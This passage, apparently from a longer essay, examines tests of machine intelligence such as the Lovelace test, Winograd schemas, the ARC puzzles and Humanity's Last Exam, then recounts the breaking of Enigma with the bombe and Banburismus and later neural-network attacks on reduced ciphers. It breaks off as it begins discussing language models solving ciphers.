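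This blocks Searle's argument but doesn't show that the robot sees, and Harnad agreed that no behavioural test can guarantee a mind. He even held that there is no evidence for anyone else's mind. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, replied that this conflicts with upgrading to the robot test, because more behaviour won't help if behaviour is no evidence of a mind. Hauser seems right about minds, but the robot test is still a better test of ability, since a machine that can describe how to lay a table may be unable to lay one.

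Harnad also doubted that a machine without a robot's abilities could pass even the typed test. He compared learning words only from other words to learning a language from a dictionary, where each definition leads only to more definitions. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" when it knew them only by hearsay. GPT-4.5 had no body and won most of its games. Those games lasted only five minutes, but language models have still done much better without a robot's abilities than Harnad's argument would suggest.

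No robot has passed Harnad's Total Turing Test. French argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that it is unnecessary because the typed test is already too hard. He compared the typed test to certifying people as strong only if they can lift an enormous rock. If nobody can lift it, nobody will be certified with a 25-tonne rock either. Failing Harnad's test would likewise reveal little about what a machine can do.

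### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected that people who build programs for the Turing test know they are only tricking the judges. Their alternative takes its name from Ada Lovelace and asks a machine to originate something. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces something, such as a story.
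2. It does so by a process it can repeat, so a hardware fault doesn't count.
3. Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

The result depends almost entirely on what counts as an explanation. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine can pass, since anyone able to build one could, with enough time, also work out how it produced its output. A language model fails on this strict reading because its makers could in principle trace every calculation, but it passes easily on a looser reading because they usually can't explain why it chose one line of a poem over another. A program with a bug that baffles its author may also pass on the looser reading.

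Riedl's replacement does not depend on whether the designer can explain the machine's output. A judge names a type of creative work and the conditions it must meet, and a referee rules out demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. One of his examples is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and his girlfriend saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The work has to meet the conditions but doesn't have to be good. Each judge adds a condition every round until the machine fails. The machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across many judges, and Riedl set no pass mark.

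In 2014, Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass, mostly because their makers had to describe the story's world to them in advance. Current language models write stories like the one about the cat on request. Their ability to do this is real and fairly broad, since nobody could have prepared them for every combination of conditions. Riedl also argued that writing stories requires planning, common sense and an understanding of other people's minds. This claim is harder to establish, because it assumes that a machine must write stories the way people do.

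### How the Winograd schemas fell

Levesque made a similar assumption about a much smaller task. Consider the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Readers know immediately that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. In 2010, Levesque proposed testing machines with pairs of sentences like these. He called them Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 thesis.

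The schemas were meant to avoid the Turing test's reliance on deception and on judges' opinions. Each question has a right answer, so evasion doesn't help. The pairing also defeats some simple tricks. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. Testers pick one of the two at random, so its expected score is 50%.

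Levesque's rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve by matching words. In one such pair, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant in one sentence and carcinogenic in the other. A program could match each adjective to its noun, since only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. Levesque expected the remaining pairs to require common sense, such as knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small.

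*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six systems at the only formal competition, in 2016, scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems taken from published texts, which the organisers meant to be about as hard as the schemas. It also reports that a language model scored 72.5% on 273 sentences from the main collection in May 2019, and that another scored 90.1% that November. People score about 95%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the second model was RoBERTa, which had received extra training for the task.

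Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences were flawed because a program could solve them by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these flaws can't explain most of RoBERTa's success.

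A later study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues gives better grounds for doubt. They tightened the scoring and corrected for clues in the sentences and for knowledge the models had picked up in training, and the models' scores fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had developed the challenge with Levesque, concluded that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, machines would have to use it too. RoBERTa was also much narrower than its score might suggest, since it could fill gaps in a text but couldn't hold a conversation.

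### Chollet's efficiency and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet generalised this complaint. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. If one person reaches a certain standard at chess in a month and another needs ten years, their equal ratings hide a large difference in how well they learn. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the credit a system earns for a task is proportional to

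skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has practised. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. The full definition averages this credit over a range of tasks. It measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute this length in general, so the formula can't directly give a model's score.

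As a practical substitute, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Here is a very small one in the same style, with letters for coloured squares and dots for empty ones:

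```
  Example 1          Example 2          Test
. R .    . . .     . B .    . . .     R . G    ? ? ?
. . . -> . . .     . Y . -> . B .     . . . -> ? ? ?
G . .    G R .     . . .    . Y .     B . .    ? ? ?
```

Both examples fit the rule that squares fall until they hit the floor or another square. Example 1 would also fit a rule that every coloured square moves to the bottom row, but in Example 2, B stops in the middle row, on top of Y. In the test grid, B is already on the floor, R lands on top of it and G falls to the bottom right. The answer is an empty top row, then "R . .", then "B . G". Someone who has never seen the puzzle must work out the rule from two examples, but a program trained on thousands of puzzles about falling squares would already have learned it. Its correct answer would get much less credit under Chollet's formula.

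The original collection, now known as ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), was hard for AI systems for several years. A more difficult set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, stayed hard for less time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

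ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan their moves. People can solve all of the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. About five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

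That score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The difference is large, as figures from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
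|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

I think Constantin (2026) goes too far in the conclusion that gives the article its title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter lets the model reuse its own earlier work, which human players can already do. But both scores were achieved by a model combined with some software. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a smaller open model that recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to a combination of many design choices.

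Success on one version of ARC has also been a poor guide to success on the next. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness may explain some of this gap. GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, although OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

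A narrow system can do fairly well too. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles. A model that small presumably can't do much else, so the result supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

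ARC scores also leave out much of Chollet's formula. A percentage doesn't show how much a model had practised on similar puzzles before the test. Systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Astra's low number of actions is better evidence of efficient learning, but it covers only the games and not the model's training.

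### A battery of abilities and a very hard exam

Another way to avoid relying on one kind of task is to test many abilities separately. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human testing. Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. Testing each ability avoids a serious weakness of the imitation game, in which small talk can leave most abilities untested.

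| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more useful than the totals. GPT-5 gained 30 points, none of them for storing long-term memories, so a model could score 90 and still be unable to learn anything lasting from its work. The total also weights every ability equally, and it stops rising for mathematics once a model matches an educated adult, so it can't distinguish a model that is good at school mathematics from one that proves new theorems.

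*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises definitions of this type for leaving open whether AGI must set its own goals as well as do well on set tasks. The difference would matter to an employer who wanted a machine to run a department. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that debates about AGI have mostly ignored research on human intelligence testing. Hendrycks and colleagues do draw on that research, but tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in machines.

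Unlike a battery of ordinary abilities, Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made it, and Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper that gave a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The use of tools makes the comparison a little uneven, but the exam had lost most of its difficulty in 22 months. ARC-AGI-3 lost its difficulty even faster, at least for models with a provider adapter.

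The rise in scores reflects a real improvement in answering difficult questions, not a lower pass mark. But the exam supplies the questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model could find a worthwhile question itself, or carry out a long project with no answer key.

### Who moves the goalposts

People impressed by these results often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by demanding something harder whenever a machine meets their standard. ARC Prize openly replaces its tests as models improve. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Because the series is designed to find whatever gap remains, it can't easily show that the gap has closed unless its designers run out of tasks.

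Replacing a test isn't necessarily unfair. The charge of unfairness fits best when someone accepts a standard in advance and abandons it only because a machine has met it. Many critics of the Winograd schemas didn't do that. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011, eight years before machines passed the test, to predict that engineers would find clever tricks for solving the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably do it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

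The people who developed the schemas changed their minds after machines succeeded, but they gave a reason that others could check. The models did much worse when researchers changed the conditions of the test. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly examines whether a model that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related tasks. If it can't, its original score overstated what it had learnt. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A set of puzzles can't establish that, although having "AGI" in their name invites people to think it can.

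The psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the paper on the schemas' defeat, responded to Astra's score in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), on the day ARC Prize announced it. He called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability was. He also expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. This prediction is more useful than simply rejecting the result, because others can check it.

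Critics who dismiss each success separately can be right about every test and still underestimate the machines, because they may miss how the tests and the systems have changed. In 2011 it seemed reasonable to think that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" means in the trophy sentence. By late 2026 ARC Prize was looking for tasks that require invention. The successful systems have also become less specialised. RoBERTa needed extra training to resolve pronouns, whereas GPT-6.2 handles both grid puzzles and unfamiliar games.

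Critics could answer the charge by saying in advance what result would change their minds, and enthusiasts could say what failure would change theirs. Kurzweil and Kapor did something like this for the Turing test when they agreed on written rules for their bet, so neither can easily change the standard now.

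## Machines built to break one kind of cipher

During the Second World War, Britain's bombes searched through Enigma settings faster than any team of clerks could, but they couldn't do unrelated tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to attack modern ciphers, and many of these networks are just as narrow. How much these machines add to the case for machine intelligence depends on how much of the code-breaking they did themselves.

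### The Enigma key

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current passed through a plugboard and three rotors to a reflector, which sent it back through them by another route to light the lamp for the enciphered letter. Each rotor was a disc whose wiring replaced every letter with another. The right-hand rotor turned one step at each keystroke and sometimes moved its neighbour, so typing the same letter twice usually lit different lamps. The recipient set up an identical machine the same way and typed in the ciphertext to get the message back.

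Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, counts the settings that faced Allied code-breakers who already knew how the Germans had wired the rotors:

- The operator put three of five rotors into the machine in a chosen order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities.
- Each rotor started in one of 26 positions, which gives 26^3 = 17,576.
- Ten cables on the plugboard swapped ten pairs of letters and left six letters alone. There are 26! ÷ (6! × 10! × 2^10) = 150,738,274,937,250 ways to do this.
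- Movable rings on two of the rotors controlled when the next rotor turned, which gives 26^2 = 676.

These multiply to about 10^23 settings, or a little under 2^77. A machine that tried a trillion settings a second would need about 3,400 years to try them all.

The plugboard accounts for most of that number, but its swaps stayed the same throughout a message. The reflector also prevented Enigma from ever enciphering a letter as itself, and it made the swaps reciprocal, so if E became A at some point in a message, A would have become E at the same point. These weaknesses let an attacker avoid most of the search, just as patterns let puzzle-solvers break jumbled alphabets despite their 2^88 keys.

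### How the bombe eliminated settings

Polish mathematicians led by Marian Rejewski read Enigma messages before the war, and built a machine called the bomba to help. It relied on a German rule that operators encipher each message's three-letter starting position twice. It also made no allowance for the plugboard, so it worked only when the letters it used had no cable attached. The Germans added cables in January 1939, and in May 1940 their army and air force dropped the double encipherment.

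Turing designed the bombe to attack the message itself. It needed a crib, which is a guess at some of the original German. In a manual he wrote in 1940, which Copeland reprints, Turing used the crib "keine Zusaetze zum Vorberiqt", meaning "no additions to preliminary report". (The Germans wrote Q for CH.) Five of its 25 letters are enough to show the method:

| Place in the message | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
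|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed German | E | I | E | E | I |
| Ciphertext | A | E | A | I | A |

Each column links two letters. Places 2 and 5 link E and A, places 3 and 10 link E and I, and place 23 links I and A. The code-breakers drew these links as a diagram called a menu and looked for loops, such as the one from E to A and back.

A loop lets codebreakers test the rotor position without knowing the plugboard. Suppose the rotors are in the right starting position and the plugboard swaps E with L. In Turing's example, the rotors turn L into H at place 2, so the plugboard must swap A with H. At place 5 they turn H back into L, which agrees with the original guess. The longer loop agrees too, because the rotors turn H into S at place 23, so the plugboard must swap I with S, and at places 3 and 10 they turn S into L.

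Suppose someone guesses that the plugboard swaps E with X. The rotors turn X into N at place 2 and N into W at place 5. The plugboard would therefore have to swap E with both X and W, which is impossible. In the same way, W leads to O, and O to F. By following all the loops, Turing could get from X to every other wrong partner for E, but never to L.

The bombe followed these consequences electrically. It contained sets of rotating drums that copied Enigma's rotors, and operators connected them with cables in the pattern of the menu. Current entered on the wire for one guess and flowed almost instantly to the wires for every other guess that followed from it. If the drums were in a wrong position, current usually reached all 26 wires, which meant that E had no possible partner, and the drums moved on. In the right position, current usually reached either 25 wires or only one, and the machine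 stopped. The wire that differed from the other 25 indicated E's likely partner.

Some stops happened by chance. If wrong positions scramble letters more or less at random, a wrong guess about E's partner has a 1 in 26 chance of passing one loop, and a 1 in 26^c chance of passing c independent loops. Each rotor order has 17,576 positions with 26 guesses at each, or 26^4 cases. The bombe should therefore make about 26^(4−c) false stops per rotor order, which is 676 with two loops, 26 with three and one with four. This fits Copeland's statement that Turing's original design generally needed at least three loops.

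The first bombe arrived at Bletchley Park in March 1940 and tried one partner for E at a time. An improved version followed in August with the diagonal board, an addition by the mathematician Gordon Welchman. Welchman used the fact that if the plugboard swaps E with L, it also swaps L with E. Wiring this into the machine produced many more contradictions, so a crib with few loops could work, and a long enough crib needed no loops. Turing quickly realised that the diagonal board would also let the bombe test all 26 partners at once.

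The bombe had to search only the rotor settings, not the 150 trillion plugboard settings. With five rotors to choose from, there were 60 × 17,576 rotor settings, about a million or 2^20, although operators sometimes had to repeat a run because they didn't know when the middle rotor had moved. Nearly all of the reduction from 2^77 possible settings came from people's reasoning before they switched the machine on.

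### What people did before and after a run

Finding a crib required people who knew the traffic well. They read large numbers of deciphered messages and kept records of stock phrases. Weather stations often opened their reports in the same way, and one station confirmed every evening that it had lit the beacons as ordered. To find where such a phrase occurred, a code-breaker slid it along the ciphertext and rejected any position where a letter lined up with itself. For a 25-letter phrase, this eliminates about 62% of the wrong positions, since the chance that no letter lines up with itself is (25/26)^25, or about 38%. Code-breakers had to use their judgment to choose among the remaining positions.

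After the bombe stopped, someone set a copy of Enigma to the settings it indicated, typed in more of the ciphertext and looked for German. At first the German contained wrong letters, because the code-breakers hadn't yet found all the plugboard swaps. They worked out the remaining settings by hand, and someone told the bombe operators by telephone to start the next job.

The German navy's version of Enigma also posed a problem that the bombe could not solve. Operators disguised the starting position of each message by a method the Poles had been unable to work out. Turing worked it out by the end of 1939, using about a hundred messages from May 1937 whose starting positions the Poles had found. On 2 May, for instance, one disguised position began with EX and another with XX, and the real starting position began with V in both cases. The pairs EX and XX also appeared in the middle of two disguised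 positions, where both stood for U.

EX and XX therefore seemed to be two ways of writing the same letter, and that letter stood for different letters in different places. Turing concluded that operators enciphered the starting position on the machine and then replaced each letter with a pair from a secret table. He could check this because one torpedo boat, which had reported by radio that it hadn't received the tables, kept using the old system for a few days. Its messages revealed the machine setting that confirmed his theory.

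The code-breakers still needed the tables, which they reconstructed with the help of documents the Royal Navy captured from German vessels. Captured papers also supplied the crib for 26 April 1940, but the first bombe took a fortnight to find that day's settings, after what a colleague called "a series of misadventures". According to Copeland, Bletchley Park was deciphering about 84,000 Enigma messages a month by the autumn of 1943, and about 200 bombes were running by the end of the war.

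### Banburismus and the weight of evidence

Bletchley Park had only five bombes in June 1941, so its code-breakers wanted to avoid testing rotor orders unnecessarily. For naval Enigma they used Banburismus, a method Turing had invented in 1939. Patrick Mahon, who worked on naval Enigma, explained it in a 1945 history that Copeland reprints. Clerks punched each message into a long strip of paper printed in nearby Banbury. They laid one strip over another, slid it along and counted the places where the holes lined up, because the two messages had the same letter at each of those places.

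The code-breakers had to decide from the number of matching letters whether two messages were correctly aligned. If the rotors were in different positions when the two operators enciphered the overlapping letters, the letters matched only by chance, about 1 time in 26. If the rotors were in the same positions, the letters matched wherever the original German did, which was about 1 time in 17 because some letters are much more common than others.

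They scored the evidence in decibans. The weight of evidence for an alignment is

10 × log₁₀ (probability of the evidence if aligned ÷ probability if not aligned)

A match is 26/17 times more probable if the messages are aligned, which is worth 10 × log₁₀(26/17), or about 1.85 decibans. A mismatch is slightly less probable if they are aligned, so it costs 10 × log₁₀((25/26) ÷ (16/17)), or about 0.093 decibans. Suppose a clerk compares 100 letters and finds 10 matches:

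- The 10 matches add 10 × 1.85 = 18.5 decibans.
- The 90 mismatches take away 90 × 0.093 = 8.4 decibans.
- The total is about 10 decibans, so the result is about ten times more probable if the messages are aligned.

Ten matches would be lucky, however. Correctly aligned messages should give about six matches in 100 letters, compared with four by chance, and six matches are worth only about 2 decibans. Because decibans are logarithmic, clerks could add up many small pieces of evidence instead of multiplying probabilities.

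Ten decibans of evidence multiplies the odds that an alignment is right by ten, so the alignment is ten times more likely to be right than wrong only if the odds were even beforehand. In Mahon's example, the disguised starting positions of two messages had the same first letter, and any one alignment had a 1 in 676 chance of being right. The odds against it were 675 to 1 before the comparison and would still be about 66 to 1 after a score of ten decibans. The code-breakers would have needed about 28 decibans to reach even odds. The same reasoning applies to any two rival explanations, such as general ability and narrow skill when a machine succeeds.

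The sum also counts each letter as separate evidence, but matches in German tend to come in runs because words and phrases repeat. A run of six matching letters is much stronger evidence than six scattered matches, so clerks searched for runs of four or more and scored them separately. Dummy messages, which made up about half the traffic at one stage, ended in strings of consonants, and these matched at a different rate. Clerks who didn't allow for them could find the puzzle impossible to solve.

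Once the code-breakers had enough good alignments, they could work out the letter at which a rotor had moved its neighbour. This letter was different for each of the first five rotors, presumably to make Enigma harder to break, but the difference helped the code-breakers identify which rotor was in the machine. According to Mahon, Banburismus could reduce the number of rotor orders to test from 276 to between 3 and 90.

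The code-breakers had their first success with Banburismus alone in November 1940, when they solved the settings for 8 May after months of work. Mahon remembered the method as "a delightful intellectual game". They stopped using it in 1943 because they had enough bombes to test every rotor order, which was quicker and simpler. The deciphered messages looked the same whether the code-breakers relied on human ingenuity or used more machine time.

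### Colossus and Turing's plans for cryptography

The engineer Thomas Flowers and his team built a different machine, Colossus, to attack a cipher that the Germans used for teleprinter messages. It began work at Bletchley Park in December 1943. Copeland calls it the first large-scale special-purpose electronic digital computer. Its operators changed what it did by setting switches and plugs, which made it more flexible than a bombe. But it had no stored program that they could exchange for another, and it was not a universal machine in Turing's sense.

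Turing discussed cryptography as a field for machine intelligence in his 1948 report. He had considered building an artificial person with cameras for eyes and motors for limbs, but thought this too slow and impracticable. He wanted subjects a machine could study with little contact with the outside world, and suggested games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, but it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement. He wrote that cryptography would "perhaps be the most rewarding".

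He explained this choice by comparing the cryptographer to a physicist. The method of encipherment corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the key for a day or a message to the physical constants that must be measured. The main difference is that a digital machine can easily handle messages and keys, whereas physics involves the outside world. A machine that did well at cryptography might therefore be practising something like scientific reasoning.

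On this comparison, the bombe did the easier part of the physicist's job, finding some of the constants after people had supplied the laws. Polish code-breakers had worked out the wiring of the rotors, and Turing had worked out the navy's system for disguising starting positions. He could not mention this in 1948 because the wartime work was still secret. A machine that received only the intercepted messages and discovered how the cipher worked would come much closer to what his comparison suggests.

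### Whether the bombe was an early form of AI

Copeland sees a direct link between the bombe and later AI. Turing circulated a paper on machine intelligence at Bletchley Park during the war. No copy survives, but Copeland thinks it was probably about machines that solve problems and learn from experience. Donald Michie, a fellow code-breaker who later founded an AI department at Edinburgh, remembered Turing often saying that machines could solve problems by searching through possible solutions, guided by rules of thumb. The bombe searched in a similar way, and people then tested what it found. AI researchers later called this approach "generate and test", and their programs usually did both parts.

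One of the bombe's attachments, which Turing described in his manual, directly used a rule of thumb. In early 1940 John Herivel guessed that an Enigma operator who had just set the rings for the day would often start his first message with the rotors where they happened to be, or close to it. Herivel said that the day's first messages could then be used to narrow 17,576 ring settings to "twenty or thirty". The attachment stopped the bombe from halting at positions that conflicted with such a guess. The guess could be wrong, but it was right often enough to save work. Copeland notes that AI researchers still rely on rules of this kind, which they call heuristics.

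Turing also designed what he called a "majority vote gadget" to weigh hypotheses about the plugboard when some of the data was unreliable. Copeland admits that the task was not demanding, but says that people would need some intelligence to do it. Turing described the bombe as "a machine for making deductions" about the plugboard, which is reasonable because it worked out the consequences of each guess.

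The bombe can just as naturally be called a special-purpose machine. It could do nothing with a message until people had supplied a crib, and it couldn't recognise German. Herivel had thought of the rule about lazy operators by imagining how they behaved, and the attachment merely applied it. The bombe also got better at its task only when engineers changed it.

People supplied the bombe's rules, but that alone doesn't exclude it from AI, because programmers also wrote the rules for the earliest AI programs. Learning is a clearer difference. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program to play draughts in 1952 and added learning in 1955, so it could improve with practice, though only at draughts.

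Copeland is probably right that the bombe belongs to the history of AI. It was an early example of search, a technique that became central to the field, and Turing's work on it plausibly shaped his later ideas about search. But this history doesn't show that the bombe was intelligent or had any general ability. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and by that definition the bombe had no intelligence, because its designers built in everything it could do.

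### Enigma on rented servers

On 1 December 2017, the company Enigma Pattern broke an Enigma message in thirteen minutes at a public demonstration. *Breaking the Enigma* (Dent-Spargo, 2018) describes the event as a showcase for both AI and cloud computing. The company used about 2,000 rented virtual servers and an AI system it had trained on Grimm's fairy tales to recognise German. ZME Science quotes the company's head data scientist, Lukasz Kuncewicz, explaining that the system looked for German and estimated the probability that a deciphered sentence was the original.

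The AI therefore did the job of the clerk who had checked the bombe's stops. It could distinguish German from nonsense, which the bombe couldn't, but that doesn't take much intelligence. Two letters picked at random from a text match 1 time in 17 if the text is German and 1 time in 26 if its letters are random, and in a long enough message that difference would be enough to separate the two.

The demonstration also seems to have started with much of the key already settled. Best Practice AI's *Enigma Pattern cracked the German WW2 Enigma code* gives the number of combinations as over 53 billion. If that is correct, the servers had to search about one two-trillionth of the 10^23 settings that Miller counts. To try all 53 billion in 12 minutes and 50 seconds, they would have had to test about 69 million a second. At that speed, testing all 10^23 settings would take about 50 million years. The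 bombe was far slower, but it used a much cleverer method that ruled out rotor positions without searching the plugboard.

The comparison came up again in May 2025, when Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, told the Guardian that Enigma would be no match for modern computing and statistics. He said it would be straightforward to recreate the logic of the bombes "in a conventional program", and that a fast computer would then do their work very quickly. Gizmodo added the words "such as ChatGPT" to this remark, and eWeek's *WWII Enigma Code 'Would Not Remotely Be a Match For' Modern AI* likewise says he was talking about an AI model.

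Wooldridge's point is about the speed of computers, and it would hold even if nobody had built a language model. A language model like ChatGPT, which is not a conventional program, could presumably write a program that imitates a bombe, but that would show that it can program a well-documented method, which Turing and Welchman had to invent.

### Neural networks against Speck and lattice problems

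Later researchers had neural networks learn part of an attack from examples. According to *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), Aron Gohr began this work in 2019 with an attack on Speck-32/64. Speck is a family of ciphers that the US National Security Agency designed for small devices. This version scrambles 32 bits at a time, using a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Each round shifts bits around, adds one half of the data to the other and mixes in some of the key. A single round offers little protection, so cryptographers test their attacks on versions with fewer rounds to see how many rounds they can break.

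Gohr used an idea from differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker enciphers two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and compares the ciphertexts. In a perfect cipher the ciphertexts would appear unrelated, but after only a few rounds of Speck they still show traces of the original difference. Gohr trained a neural network on many pairs of ciphertexts, some from messages with the chosen difference and others random, and it learnt to estimate which kind a pair was. Cryptographers call such a program a distinguisher.

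A distinguisher can help to find a key. The attacker guesses the part of the key used in the last round and uses it to undo that round for many pairs of ciphertexts. If the guess is right, the results have been through one round fewer, so the network detects more traces of the difference. A wrong guess makes the results look more random. Each pair provides only a little evidence, so Gohr's method turns the network's estimates into logarithms of odds and adds them up, as the clerks at Bletchley Park did with decibans.

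This attack applied only to reduced-round versions of the cipher. Even the best attack that Fluri and colleagues list for Speck-32/64, from 2023, reaches 14 of the 22 rounds and needs about 2^61 operations. Gohr's result attracted attention because the network had found useful patterns that the standard differential method missed. In 2021, Adrien Benamira and colleagues worked out what many of these patterns were. The network was using differences in the data one or two rounds before the end, and the researchers could get nearly the same accuracy without a neural network.

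The other line of work began in 2022 with SALSA, a system by Emily Wenger and colleagues. It attacks a problem called learning with errors, which underlies several encryption systems meant to resist quantum computers. The secret is a list of numbers. The attacker sees other lists, each with a total calculated from that list and the secret and then changed slightly.

In a toy example, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and all sums wrap round at 17, as hours do at 12. For the list (5, 11, 9), multiplying each number by the matching part of the secret and adding gives 5 + 0 + 9 = 14. A small random error might change this to 15. Without such errors, an attacker could use school algebra to recover the secret from a few examples. But the errors add up as the attacker combines equations, and the problem becomes extremely hard for long lists.

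SALSA trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict the total for a given list. A network that does this well must have learned something about the secret, and the attacker can extract that information by changing one number in the list at a time. In the example, changing 11 to 12 leaves the correct total the same, so the second part of the secret is 0. Changing 5 to 6 raises the total by one, so the first part is 1.

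The original SALSA solved only small problems whose secrets consisted mostly of zeros. Such problems are much easier than those behind real encryption standards. Later versions, called Picante, Verde and Fresca, handled longer lists and more kinds of secret, partly because researchers used established mathematical methods to simplify the data before training. Much of the progress came from human preparation, as it had with the bombe.

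These networks learnt their part of the attack from examples, which the bombe could not do, but they were still specialised. Gohr's network accepts pairs of Speck ciphertexts with one chosen difference and has to be retrained for any other cipher. SALSA was in one way even narrower than the bombe, because it had to train a new model for each secret, while the bombe could look for a new Enigma key every day. None of these systems could read the description of an unfamiliar cipher and decide how to attack it, which general-purpose language models can now do.

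## How well language models break ciphers under test

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers moved from testing language models on schoolbook ciphers to testing them on designs that professional cryptographers had proposed as standards. A high score meant something different on each test, and the most demanding test shows how much a count of broken ciphers can leave out.

### The cipher in the o1 announcement

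In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and showed an early version solving a small cipher. Without explaining the method, the user gave one worked example, in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stood for "Think step by step", and asked the model to decode a second message the same way.

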